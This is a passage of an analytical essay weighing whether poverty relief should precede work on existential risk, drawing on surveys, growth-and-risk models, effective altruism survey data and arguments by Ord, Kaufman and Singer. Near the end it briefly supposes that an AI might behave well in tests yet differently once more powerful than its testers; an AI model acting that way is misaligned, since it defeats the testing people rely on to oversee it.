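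If Inglehart was right, relief could raise readiness, but slowly. A child protected by a bed net this year may vote in about twenty years and run a ministry in forty. The survey also has no questions about extinction. The closest widely studied subject is the environment, and surveys in the early 1990s found plenty of concern about it in poor countries too. Inglehart attributed this to the severe pollution people there could see around them. But nobody can see a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, so concern about existential risk would have to come from values or from outreach.

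The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis suggests a faster effect. It holds that people can only worry so much, so concern about the environment falls when other worries grow. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier studies in which the 2008 recession displaced concern about climate change. People showed this partly by doubting that the problem was real or severe.

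The pandemic was a harder test of the hypothesis, and the results mostly went against it. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of fairly strict lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

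Britons did talk about climate change less during the pandemic. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of British tweets with a known location in the year before the pandemic, and in 0.064% from March to August 2020. So public attention to the issue fell even though beliefs about it did not change. This matters for readiness because politicians respond to attention as well as to belief.

The study may have missed an effect of the pandemic, because school strikes, Australian wildfires and a new British climate law could have raised concern over the same 14 months. A third of the people in the first survey also did not answer the second. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of more people's pool of worry since the recession. Worry about engineered pathogens and advanced AI is probably less established, so a recession might displace it more easily.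 *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes other evidence as mixed too. It cites research showing that worry about the climate falls during armed conflicts, and that pressing daily concerns may weaken it among people in hardship.

The main problem for the readiness argument is that this research examines what happens when people gain a new worry, while the argument depends on what happens when they lose an old one. It assumes they will then take up a danger they had hardly considered, but a family that no longer fears malaria may start to worry about school fees rather than existential risk.

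*Credible Threat* provides more direct evidence on what makes people support prevention. People who saw pandemic coronavirus or climate change as a greater threat were more likely to want the government to fund research on reducing it, even after the analysis allowed for their politics and moral concerns. This is only a correlation, but if perceiving a threat does lead people to support prevention, outreach can change that perception directly, while relief can at best free people to pay attention to the threat.

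### Do richer societies buy more safety?

In one economic theory, wealth alone makes a society readier. Simon Kuznets observed in 1955 that inequality seemed to rise and then fall as countries developed. According to *The two sides of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2022), other economists proposed in the 1990s that pollution follows the same path, and they called this the environmental Kuznets curve. Kuznets's pattern is a shaky precedent, since the economist Thomas Piketty regards it as a coincidence.

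Leopold Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, proposed a similar curve for existential risk. In his model, people can work on making consumer goods or on making "safety goods", which include everything from secure laboratories to arms treaties. They can also do research that improves either kind. The risk of catastrophe at any time is

risk = *k* × *C*^ε / *H*^β

where *C* is total consumption, *H* is the total amount of safety goods and *k* is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β how strongly safety goods lower it.

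Suppose, with invented numbers, that ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3. If consumption and safety goods both double, the risk rises by about 7% (a factor of 2^0.1). A society that always devotes the same share of its effort to safety would therefore face more risk each time its economy doubled, and would be certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually.

But as people grow richer, each extra purchase adds less to their welfare, and staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes relatively more valuable. In one version of the standard formula, if a year of life is worth three years' consumption today, then after consumption per person doubles it will be worth seven years' consumption at the new, doubled level. People respond by moving workers and scientists into safety. If consumption then rises by 10% while safety goods quadruple, the risk falls by about 31%.

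Under moderate assumptions, the risk first rises, because the society can already build dangerous things but isn't yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety. The risk then falls towards zero. If ε is too far above β and research becomes harder too quickly, no amount of spending prevents an eventual catastrophe.

The people in Aschenbrenner's model are impatient and don't care about future generations. As they grow richer, they buy more safety because they want to live. This is the best available support for premise 3, since it gives a definite reason why a richer society would be readier even if nobody's values change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this change a "pivot to safety" and considers models of this kind consistent with the data.

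The result depends on some strong assumptions. The model assumes that a single decision-maker allocates all of society's labour optimally, knowing how consumption and safety affect the risk. It also assumes that population keeps growing, which its long-run economic growth depends on. Thorstad mentions, in another context, that the best demographic projections have the world's population shrinking.

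Thorstad, whose wider argument is that high risk makes reducing it less valuable, calls the Kuznets curve one of the best reasons to expect risk to fall, but he has two main doubts about it. First, people who fear extinction mostly fear AI and bioterrorism, which come from new technology and have little to do with how much people consume. Second, technology is harder to divide into safe and dangerous kinds. For example, full protection from asteroids would require a way to deflect them, but Toby Ord and others oppose developing one because someone could use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

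He also doubts the assumption of a single wise decision-maker. Protection from extinction benefits every country, so each would prefer the others to pay for it. Elected politicians also have reason to prefer results before the next election. So a society that would be safe if it spent its money well may still spend it badly.

Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell have since revised the model several times under the same title. In the January 2025 version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), risk depends on the level of technology, and society chooses how much potential consumption to give up for safety. A Kuznets curve can still appear, which largely answers Thorstad's first doubt. His second doubt remains, because the curve still appears only if policy is close to the best possible.

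Spending on safety also requires people to know about the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if a powerful AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk, people may never take the necessary measures. A rich society can be willing to pay for safety and still not know which measures it needs. In 2019 the United States was one of the richest countries in history, yet it spent very little on biosecurity.

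### When growth speeds up the danger

Economic growth also pays for the laboratories and computers that create new dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth often does not increase the total risk, because the risk depends on how long a society stays at each stage of technology as well as on how dangerous that stage is. Suppose that a certain level of technology carries a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. The total risk is about 9.5% if humanity takes 100 years to get past that level, and about 4.9% if it takes 50.

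This reasoning applies to dangers that persist for as long as a technology exists, such as nuclear arsenals. Other dangers come from the act of inventing something, such as when a laboratory creates a new virus or a company switches on an AI without knowing what it will do. If each such step has a fixed chance of disaster, taking the steps faster does not directly change the total risk. If taking several steps at once is more dangerous than taking them in turn, going faster can increase that risk.

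Faster technological progress can also make things worse when safety policy can't keep up. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, policy improves at a fixed pace, regardless of how fast technology advances. A modest rate of technological progress leaves humanity some chance of surviving indefinitely, while a faster rate makes an eventual catastrophe certain. This is probably the most relevant case for AI, because laws and treaties take years to negotiate however quickly AI improves.

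Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusions have become a little more cautious. In their abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that faster progress typically increases total risk only if policy fails badly enough or the speed itself is dangerous. By December 2025, they had concluded that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). Faster progress brings more consumption without more total risk until growth reaches that rate, after which a society has to choose between more consumption and less risk.

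Carl Shulman raised a more basic objection in a 2019 discussion of the original model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that fear of defeat by a rival can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich people are. The Manhattan Project fits his argument better than it fits the Kuznets curve, since a rich country built the bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. Shulman's argument also makes Sinick's first suggestion look more important than his third, provided that stability means trust between great powers.

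None of this makes poverty relief dangerous. A physician trained in public health and tropical medicine argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that any harmful acceleration would come mainly from growth in the countries that develop new technologies. Moving money from those countries to poorer ones might even slightly slow the development of dangerous technologies. That seems right, but it weakens the case for relief as a safety measure, because much of the research and regulation that would lower the risk also takes place in rich countries, and growth elsewhere does little to speed it up.

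### Do the two concerns compete?

Critics of work on existential risk from AI often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. If concerns about present and future dangers competed in this way, the order in which a society took them up would matter a great deal.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants were still much more worried about present harms than catastrophic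 risks.

This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of concern about AI, and it agrees with the British findings from the pandemic. But reading a few headlines in a survey is much weaker exposure than years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. People can worry about two problems at once, but money a grant-maker spends on one is no longer available for the other. WHO's malaria and smallpox campaigns, for example, certainly competed for money.

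The experiments tested whether hearing about extinction makes people forget present harms, and showed that it doesn't. The case for relief first depends on the reverse effect, that present suffering prevents people from caring about extinction. The physician on the Forum believed something like this about governments. He expected little international cooperation on existential risks other than climate change while extreme poverty remained widespread. His reasons were that eliminating poverty comes first among the United Nations' development goals and that basic needs come before remote threats. A commenter replied that the UN's disaster agency had already begun to consider existential risks.

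### Whose readiness, and how much of it?

Relief mostly benefits people in poor countries, while most decisions that affect existential risk are made elsewhere. American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI systems, and distributing bed nets in Malawi can't do much to change what American legislators or Chinese officials think of those systems. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception because India, Pakistan and North Korea have them, but malaria charities have no obvious influence on those governments' military plans.

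The case for relief is strongest for pandemics. An outbreak can start anywhere, and staff at a clinic that treats malaria may be the first to notice a new disease. Containing it would depend on families' cooperation, as it did with smallpox. Better clinics and more trust in health workers would therefore help in an engineered pandemic, even if nobody in the country had thought about extinction. However, a donor who wanted this benefit would look for programmes that train staff and detect outbreaks, and might fund those rather than bed nets.

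A rough calculation shows how much one donation might reduce the risk of catastrophe through growth. Suppose that $10,000 of relief permanently raises the world's output by $1,000 a year, which would be an excellent return. The world economy grows by roughly $3 trillion a year, so the donation moves it forward by about a hundredth of a second. Assume also that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's more hopeful case applies, and that the donation shortens the dangerous period by the same amount. At Shulman and Thornley's estimate of a 1.85% risk per decade, the chance of catastrophe falls by about 6 in 10 trillion.

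Shulman and Thornley thought that $400 billion of preventive measures would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. At that rate, $10,000 would cut it by 250 in 10 trillion, about 40 times as much as the same sum spent on relief. Both figures are very uncertain. The figure for relief assumes that growth in a poor country speeds up safety research everywhere, which favors relief, and the figure for prevention depends on Shulman and Thornley's least secure number. Relief would reduce the risk more only if the preventive measures were less than a fortieth as effective as they thought, or if relief raised readiness in some way that had a much larger effect than growth.

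A participant in an older LessWrong discussion reached a similar view without the arithmetic. Her strong guess was that direct work on existential risk would do more, even after counting the later effects of saving lives. Few people were working on the main causes of existential risk, so she thought some cheap opportunities probably remained.

The calculation leaves out the most certain benefit of the donation. Spending $10,000 on bed nets would probably save at least one child's life. By comparison, a cut of 6 in 10 trillion in the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people saves 0.003 lives on average among people alive today. Saving the child is a much better reason to give than the later effect on readiness, at least for a donor thinking of present people.

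### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis, who wrote the essay with the opera example, warned against assuming that the best option for one goal is also the best for another. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a donor can choose among 100 programmes, and that their scores for saving lives and for raising readiness follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. The programme that saves the most lives will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on that score, but only about 1.25 above average for readiness. It will raise readiness more than nearly nine in ten of the programmes, but the best programme for readiness will still be about 1.25 standard deviations ahead of it. Lewis likewise thought that the best thing for one cause would probably be pretty good for another.

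Lewis also thought that people tend to make this mistake by leaving out a step in the argument. Supporters of relief argue that its effects are well established, while the effects of work on the far future are speculative. But the evidence for bed nets shows that they prevent malaria, and their effect on extinction is speculative too. Supporters still have to show that this effect is less speculative than that of direct work.

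One test he suggests is to compare people who supported poverty relief before they heard about existential risk with people who met the two ideas in the opposite order. If the first group concludes much more often that relief is best for both goals, that suggests bias. They could still be right, since long experience of relief work might have taught them something that others had missed.

The physician on the Forum gave the fullest reply. He had cited Lewis's warning and admitted that he might be rationalising his career choice. He was fairly confident that reducing poverty would not harm the long-term future. He was less confident that it could greatly improve that future if donors planned for this, and least confident that it might reduce existential risk better than work aimed at specific dangers.

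He supports the last claim by arguing that the worst danger of the next few centuries may be something nobody has yet imagined, which research on a particular risk would not address. If more people were educated and secure, more talent would be available to deal with any danger that appeared. Poor people are also more likely to die in most global disasters, so reducing poverty could help enough of them survive for civilisation to recover. AI safety and biosecurity were also attracting more interest, which should make each additional dollar there less valuable, while hardly anyone was planning development work around existential risk.

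He imagined a world that stopped all work on specific extinction risks until it had become fairer and more capable. He thought such a world would be better in the long run at dealing with danger than one that had spent its development money on extinction risks from the start. But he recognized that everybody might die before the benefit arrived, and he recommended neither extreme.

The reply makes a good case for a mixture of efforts, but it doesn't establish premise 4. The physician named electoral reform, better decision-making in institutions and international cooperation as other ways to prepare for unknown dangers, and did not show that reducing poverty would work better. He hoped that someone else would study the right balance.

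He did avoid the pattern that made Lewis most suspicious, because taking the long-term future seriously changed what he recommended. He wanted donors to shift from programmes chosen for the number of lives they measurably save to work on education, capable leadership and the causes of poverty. Someone who accepts his case for starting with poverty would therefore have to stop funding bed nets, unless she funds them to save children's lives rather than to make society readier.

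## Does starting with humanitarian causes bring people to existential risk later?

Humanitarian relief may change some of its donors even if it does little to make society as a whole readier. In 2011 Sinick told LessWrong readers that spreading the word about GiveWell promotes a culture of effective philanthropy, which would probably interest some people in reducing existential risk. He was addressing readers who did not give to SIAI because they felt they didn't understand the issues, cared more about people alive today, or worried about rewarding SIAI as it was then.

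This recruitment argument is easier to defend than the claim that relief makes society readier, because it requires only that a few of the people who learn to give carefully to the poor later turn to existential risk, even if public opinion stays the same. But it is a reason to begin with humanitarian causes only if starting there brings in more people, or people with more to offer, than talking about existential risk from the start would.

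### Ord and GiveWell

Toby Ord is the best-known person to have moved from humanitarian causes to existential risk. He first worked on global health and poverty, and advised the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the British government. He found that his money could do hundreds of times as much good for poor people as for himself, so he pledged to give away at least a tenth of what he earned. In 2009 he founded Giving What We Can for people who wanted to make a similar pledge. Thousands joined, and together they promised more than £1 billion over their lifetimes. In 2020 Ord published *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, in which he wrote that he had come to the subject only reluctantly.

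GiveWell took a similar path with much more money. In 2011 it began a project to look for good uses of money beyond the few charities backed by strong evidence. It developed the project with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who also gave to the charities GiveWell recommended. The project became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving. So an organisation that started by comparing health charities helped create the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

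Both cases depended on people who had not started with poverty. Ord had colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute who were already studying extinction, and GiveWell's staff were questioning SIAI about its plans by early 2011. If everyone had followed the advice to begin with conventional problems, Ord and GiveWell would have had no existential risk research to discover.

### How many people change cause

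Ord also helped to start effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find the most effective ways to help others. Surveys of its members give some idea of how common his path is. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they favoured when they joined. Among those who named their original cause, 57% had started with global poverty. Rethink Priorities did not ask directly which cause people had moved to, but when respondents had to choose one broad cause from a short list, 53% of those who had changed chose the long-term future, which included existential risk.

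Of the people who put the long-term future first, 55% had changed cause since joining. If 57% of them had originally chosen poverty as their cause, the same share as among all changers, then about 31% of the people who put the long-term future first had switched from poverty. This estimate is rough because people who switched from poverty may have been more or less likely than other changers to choose the long-term future.

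Hurford and Barnett (2017) followed 184 people who had answered both the 2015 and 2017 surveys, and counted how many began or stopped rating each cause as a top or near-top priority. For AI, 36 people began and 7 stopped, a net gain of 29. For poverty, 9 began and 17 stopped, a net loss of 8. Other work on the far future had a net gain of 14. Because only 17 people stopped prioritizing poverty, at least 19 of the 36 who began prioritizing AI did so without dropping poverty.

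Effective altruists often described their movement as a funnel, in which poverty attracts newcomers and AI comes to seem a more reasonable cause as they hear more about it. Hurford and Barnett found only partial support for this. In the 2017 survey, people who had learned of effective altruism by 2013 ranked poverty lower than later arrivals did, which fits the funnel idea. But in the 2015 survey, newcomers were less keen on poverty than veterans were. Some of the veterans surveyed in 2017 may therefore have cared less about poverty from the beginning.

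The surveys also miss people who joined because of poverty and left when the conversation turned to AI. Suppose that 100 people join because of poverty, 20 turn to existential risk, 40 stay with poverty and 40 leave. A survey of the 60 who remain would find that a third had turned to existential risk, although only a fifth of the original 100 had. Those who stayed were also in a movement where people talked about AI a great deal. Someone who gives to a malaria charity and never meets effective altruists is much less likely to hear the arguments, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary donors.

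How people entered the movement also seems to have had a lasting effect on their priorities. Rethink Priorities compared members while controlling for factors such as sex, politics and membership of various groups. People who arrived through The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes giving to the poor, had 2.3 times the odds of rating poverty more highly. Those who arrived through 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, had 1.9 times the odds of rating AI more highly. The statistical models explained little of the variation, and people probably chose a route that suited views they already held. Still, the route may matter to an organisation that wants recruits for existential risk.

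By 2024, AI had risen to tie with global health and poverty as the members' highest-rated cause. Highly engaged members wanted 39% of the movement's resources to go to long-term causes, while less engaged members wanted 30%. Longer exposure may have changed people's minds, or people who disliked the emphasis on AI may have avoided getting more involved.

Another survey, in the winter of 2023–24, asked members whether they would have joined if the movement had not been working on the causes that interested them most at the time. About 57% thought it at least probable that they would have, and 32% thought it more likely that they would not. This gives some support for working on several causes, since the movement might have lost nearly a third of these people without the ones that first attracted them. But some of them were presumably attracted by AI rather than by a humanitarian cause.

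### Keeping the money until a better charity appears

In 2010 Sinick already thought that a good existential risk charity would do more good than GiveWell's charities. He said he gave to GiveWell's charities partly to signal that he cared about transparency and so encourage other charities to improve. A commenter replied that he should instead put his money in a donor-advised fund and announce what a charity would have to do to receive it. The commenter argued that giving to the wrong field showed that Sinick would rather waste money by his own standards than withhold it.

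The same reply applies to the recruitment argument. Suppose a donor has $10,000 and expects a good existential risk charity to appear in five years. In a fund earning 5% interest, the money would grow to about $12,800 by then. Spending it on bed nets now would do more to reduce existential risk only if it led other people to give over $12,800 more than they otherwise would have. A single gift will rarely have that effect. The donor can also recommend GiveWell to friends while her own money stays in the fund, though they may find her less convincing if she doesn't give to its charities herself.

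A fund also stops donors from taking the money back to spend on themselves, and lets them give a large sum all at once, which gives them more influence over what a charity does with it. But the fund that the commenters discussed needed $5,000 to open and charged at least $60 a year, which would have been a lot for a student.

Other commenters defended Sinick's decision to give immediately. They thought his donations showed that he would back his words with money, whereas sceptics might suspect a donor who saved in a fund of raising the standard whenever a charity met it. In 2011 Sinick saw a strong case for saving, because donors would have better information later, but he said that saving made him uncomfortable. He suggested GiveWell's charities to people who felt the same way. That discomfort is a sensible reason to give now for someone who might otherwise lose the habit, but it concerns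 the donor's own motivation and would apply even if nobody else followed their example.

### Trust and delay

One LessWrong reader called Sinick's 2011 suggestion "dark arts", the forum's term for manipulative persuasion. Another saw nothing manipulative in it and thought it was a straightforward account of his views.

Sinick stated his hope about existential risk in the same post, so it would be hard to accuse him of hiding it. But if a movement advertises poverty relief to newcomers while its leaders privately hope they will move on to another cause, recruits who discover this may distrust the leaders' later arguments about extinction, including the good ones.

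A prominent advocate of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, has raised a related problem. He is nervous about any plan that promotes neither what its supporters fundamentally care about nor a weaker version of it. Two groups may agree on what to do today and then disagree when the evidence changes or more money arrives. People recruited to help the poor would have every right to keep helping them.

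The humanitarian route can also be slow. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area nine years after GiveWell's founding. The survey suggests that individuals can move faster. People who had changed cause had been in the movement for an average of 3.6 years when they answered, so their average time to change was no longer than that. But this average leaves out anyone who changed after answering, and people who change cause may still need several years of training. A delay of five or ten years could matter a great deal for AI, though it matters little for asteroids.

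### Do warnings about extinction put people off?

The humanitarian route would be worth some delay if direct appeals failed. The best evidence that they do comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came only fourth of the six themes.

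Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They are advocates who want the public to demand regulation of AI, and they conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. But the test only ranked short messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked theme might have persuaded some people. It also did not include a message about malaria or global poverty. At most, it supports starting with harms from AI that people can picture, which is a different strategy from starting with humanitarian causes.

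Other researchers compared existential risk with effective giving more directly in a pilot study. About 1,200 British adults read short descriptions of several causes and ideas and rated how much they liked each from 1 to 7. AI safety averaged 6.00 and global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95. Effective giving, which is close to what GiveWell promotes, averaged 5.65, and longtermism came last at 4.75. Participants most wanted to learn more about global catastrophic risk reduction. AI safety did about as well, and longtermism was last again.

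Two related American pilot studies suggest that much depends on wording. Among about 2,100 adults, longtermism did badly whether people saw the word, a description or both. In a sample of about 1,400, a description of pandemic preparedness that mentioned the possible destruction of humanity was about as popular as a milder one. Liking a description is a much smaller step than changing careers, and people may like "AI safety" without thinking of extinction. But these results give no reason to think that effective giving is the more attractive subject to start with.

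A lecture allows a fuller argument than a one-line message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people answered the same questions before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

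Newcomers changed their minds most. Among 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soares was assessing his own talk, and he and Kestin measured opinions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted or led to any action.

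These findings are compatible with the poor results for extinction messages in the survey of Americans. A campaign for a new law has to interest people who would never attend such a lecture, while a research field needs a few people who would. Kestin and Soares also cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Most of those who agreed had presumably not come to that opinion through charity for the poor.

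### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to put most of its new effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while continuing to advise on many others. Its main reasons for the change, given in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), were that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that there was a window to influence it before laws and norms were settled. 80,000 Hours kept its older advice online, but planned to do less to build the effective altruism movement and little or no research on careers unrelated to AI.

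In the discussion that followed 80,000 Hours (2025), one critic wrote that effective altruism was losing one of its "most trusted entry points". The critic argued that 80,000 Hours had been able to help people find useful work even if they did not share its views on AI, and wanted it to keep its broad service under the old name and launch the AI work separately. Peter Singer had similarly warned in 2019 that making existential risk the public face of effective altruism could prevent it from becoming a broad movement.

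In one reply, 80,000 Hours accepted that a narrower focus might lose some of its traditional audience, which could even reduce its effect on AI. But a broad focus, it said, could miss new audiences and would not honestly convey how urgent the organisation thought the problem was. Binksmith, also replying for 80,000 Hours, hoped that an explicit focus would make its views clearer. This approach avoids the danger of misleading recruits, but loses some people who would have come for another cause.

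80,000 Hours called the decision a bet and did not publish figures comparing the recruits each approach would bring. Its choice is still informative, because it had years of experience with both kinds of visitor. The choice may also reflect the organization's funding. According to the encyclopedia article *80,000 Hours*, its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which had given it more than $20 million by 2025.

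A humanitarian start is therefore one of several ways people come to care about existential risk. It can reach people who would have ignored a warning about extinction, especially if they later meet others who work on existential risk, as Ord did. It isn't necessary, since 45% of the surveyed effective altruists who put the long-term future first had not changed cause since joining. The argument also gives someone already convinced that existential risk matters most no reason to work on poverty first, though it does give her a reason to welcome people who arrive through GiveWell.

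## If readiness does not settle the order, what should one person weigh?

A person can reject the readiness argument and still have good reasons to begin with poverty or disease. She might think that research on a distant danger will go better once the danger is closer, or that she should first help people who are suffering now. She might also doubt that she can change the chance of extinction.

### When to do which kind of work

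Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. He imagined a woman who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another risk was worse, or that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or regulation might have achieved more than research. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but starting so early made her success depend more on luck. Other things being equal, an hour of work on a risk is worth more the closer the danger is.

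Ord then gave reasons for starting early. A group that trains specialists in the wrong risk wastes more effort each year until it notices, so people should settle on a direction as soon as they can. Someone who learns a skill at 25 can use it for far longer than someone who learns it at 55. Money and movements also need time to grow. Invested money might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades, and recruits who bring in other recruits can multiply faster than that. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that very fast growth might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

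He applied this to AI using a survey of experts. The experts' median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers, so most of the danger seemed to be 25 to 35 years away. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on setting direction, building skills and growing the field, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later. Over that time, a person's best career might change from recruiting people to acquiring money or influence, and then to specialised technical work.

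Ord's advice resembles the readiness argument because both postpone direct work. But he wanted people to spend the delay preparing for that work, and his reasoning gives no grounds for choosing bed nets as preparation.

Replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought Ord had undervalued direct work, because besides attracting researchers, it teaches things that planning cannot. The reader added that a movement that saves its effort for later may have disbanded by then. Another reader argued that early researchers do a larger share of the total work. Someone answered that they also take the easiest problems and leave harder ones for others, which cancels the advantage. That seems right if others would have solved the easy problems in time, but not if the danger arrives first.

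Ord's decade of preparation is now over, and he expects AI to arrive sooner than the experts did in 2014. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He sees an 80% chance that it comes between three and 100 years from now, and about a one in five chance that it comes within five years.

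Ord uses a book as an example of slow work. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he once thought AI might be too close for him to write another. But a one-in-five chance of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. However, AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after accounting for both effects.

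In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, posted in August 2026, Ord agreed that work aimed at an early arrival of AI is more concrete and more neglected than work aimed at a late one, but he still favoured a balanced portfolio. The two kinds of work overlap to some extent. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that researchers who prepare for an early arrival form a community that can turn to other problems if AI comes late.

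For AI, then, nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014. It is still a strong reason to wait on dangers that may not appear until the next century, and Ord thought in 2014 that the 22nd century might well be riskier than the 21st.

### Knowing whether the work succeeds

In *Why Global Poverty?*, a talk at a conference of effective altruists, Jeff Kaufman (2015) argued for putting poverty first because aid workers can find out whether they are succeeding. He began by comparing the cost of saving a life. The US Environmental Protection Agency would require power plants to spend up to about $9.1 million to prevent one death, while GiveWell roughly estimated at the time that bed nets saved a life for $2,300. Kaufman wrote the talk in the two hours before he gave it, so it's fairer to judge the main argument than the details.

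A shopper who buys something useless can complain or go to another shop, but the recipient of a useless gift has less power, and a charity mostly buys gifts. Kaufman thought that charities therefore have to find their own ways to discover mistakes, such as running experiments or giving recipients cash to spend as they choose. He did not see how anyone could do this for AI risk. Researchers might decide that a safe AI needed certain properties, prove theorems about them and win the respect of mathematicians. Their work would still seem to be going well even if they had chosen the wrong theorems.

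He placed asteroids at the other extreme. People understood that danger well, and he trusted governments to have funded the work adequately. He suspected there might be risks in between, where an extra person could make measurable progress on something governments had missed, but he knew of no good candidates. He divided his own efforts about equally between building the effective altruism movement and helping people directly, and he thought poverty was the best choice for direct help.

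One critic asked readers to imagine a driver on an empty road who sees a man with a flat tyre and, further on, someone lying motionless. The driver can change a tyre and has no medical training, but most people would say he should go to the person on the ground. The comparison shows that confidence in a method doesn't outweigh every difference in importance. It is less helpful for deciding what to do next, because the driver will know within a minute whether the person is breathing, whereas Kaufman complained that AI researchers might never get that kind of answer.

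Seven years later, Kaufman had largely changed his mind. In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"*, Kaufman (2022) wrote that he had become far more sceptical that governments had such dangers under control. He had watched them respond to a pandemic and had come to think that each country has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe when most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. His complaint about AI research had mainly been about MIRI's theorems. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared about a year after his talk, had an enormous effect on the field, and he liked its emphasis on work that experiments could correct.

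He also thought he had misapplied a distinction between two phases of work. The first phase includes exploring options and building the capacity to act. The second includes distributing nets, detecting outbreaks and stopping people from illegally making dangerous DNA. In 2015 he had looked for second-phase projects on existential risk, found none and moved on. He now thought that finding such projects had been a strong candidate for first-phase work. Other people had done it, and by 2022 there were several concrete projects in biosecurity alone.

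His new conclusion treated careers and donations differently. He thought existential risk would probably be the better choice for someone leaving a well-paid job to do directly useful work, depending on personal fit. He did not recommend moving donations away from poverty, because the solid projects on existential risk seemed short of people and time to grow, not money.

Kaufman's original test is still good, and some work on existential risk now passes it. A team that wants to catch an engineered pathogen can check whether its methods catch ordinary outbreaks. Work on superintelligence is harder to check, because an AI that behaves well in tests might behave differently once it is more powerful than the people testing it. The test gives a donor a reason to prefer some existential risk projects over others, and also a reason to consider bed nets.

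### Singer's warning

In the essay where he defended helping people out of poverty, Singer also warned that comparing everything with extinction can shrink present problems "to almost nothing" and provide an excuse for almost anything that improves humanity's odds of survival. He credited the point to the writer Phil Torres.

Some invented numbers show how the shrinking happens. Suppose that the future will contain 10 million billion people if humanity survives. A one-in-a-trillion improvement in the chance of survival is then worth 10,000 lives on average. Anyone who accepts this calculation without further limits should let 9,000 people die to gain that improvement, and will regard one child with malaria as negligible.

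Singer gave historical examples of people using distant goals to excuse crimes. Lenin and Stalin justified theirs by pointing to the communist society Marx had predicted, and the Nazis justified theirs by pointing to a "Thousand-Year Reich". He didn't accuse today's advocates of wanting atrocities, but noted that Marx had not foreseen Stalin's crimes either. He recommended reducing the risk of extinction by means that also benefit people living now or soon.

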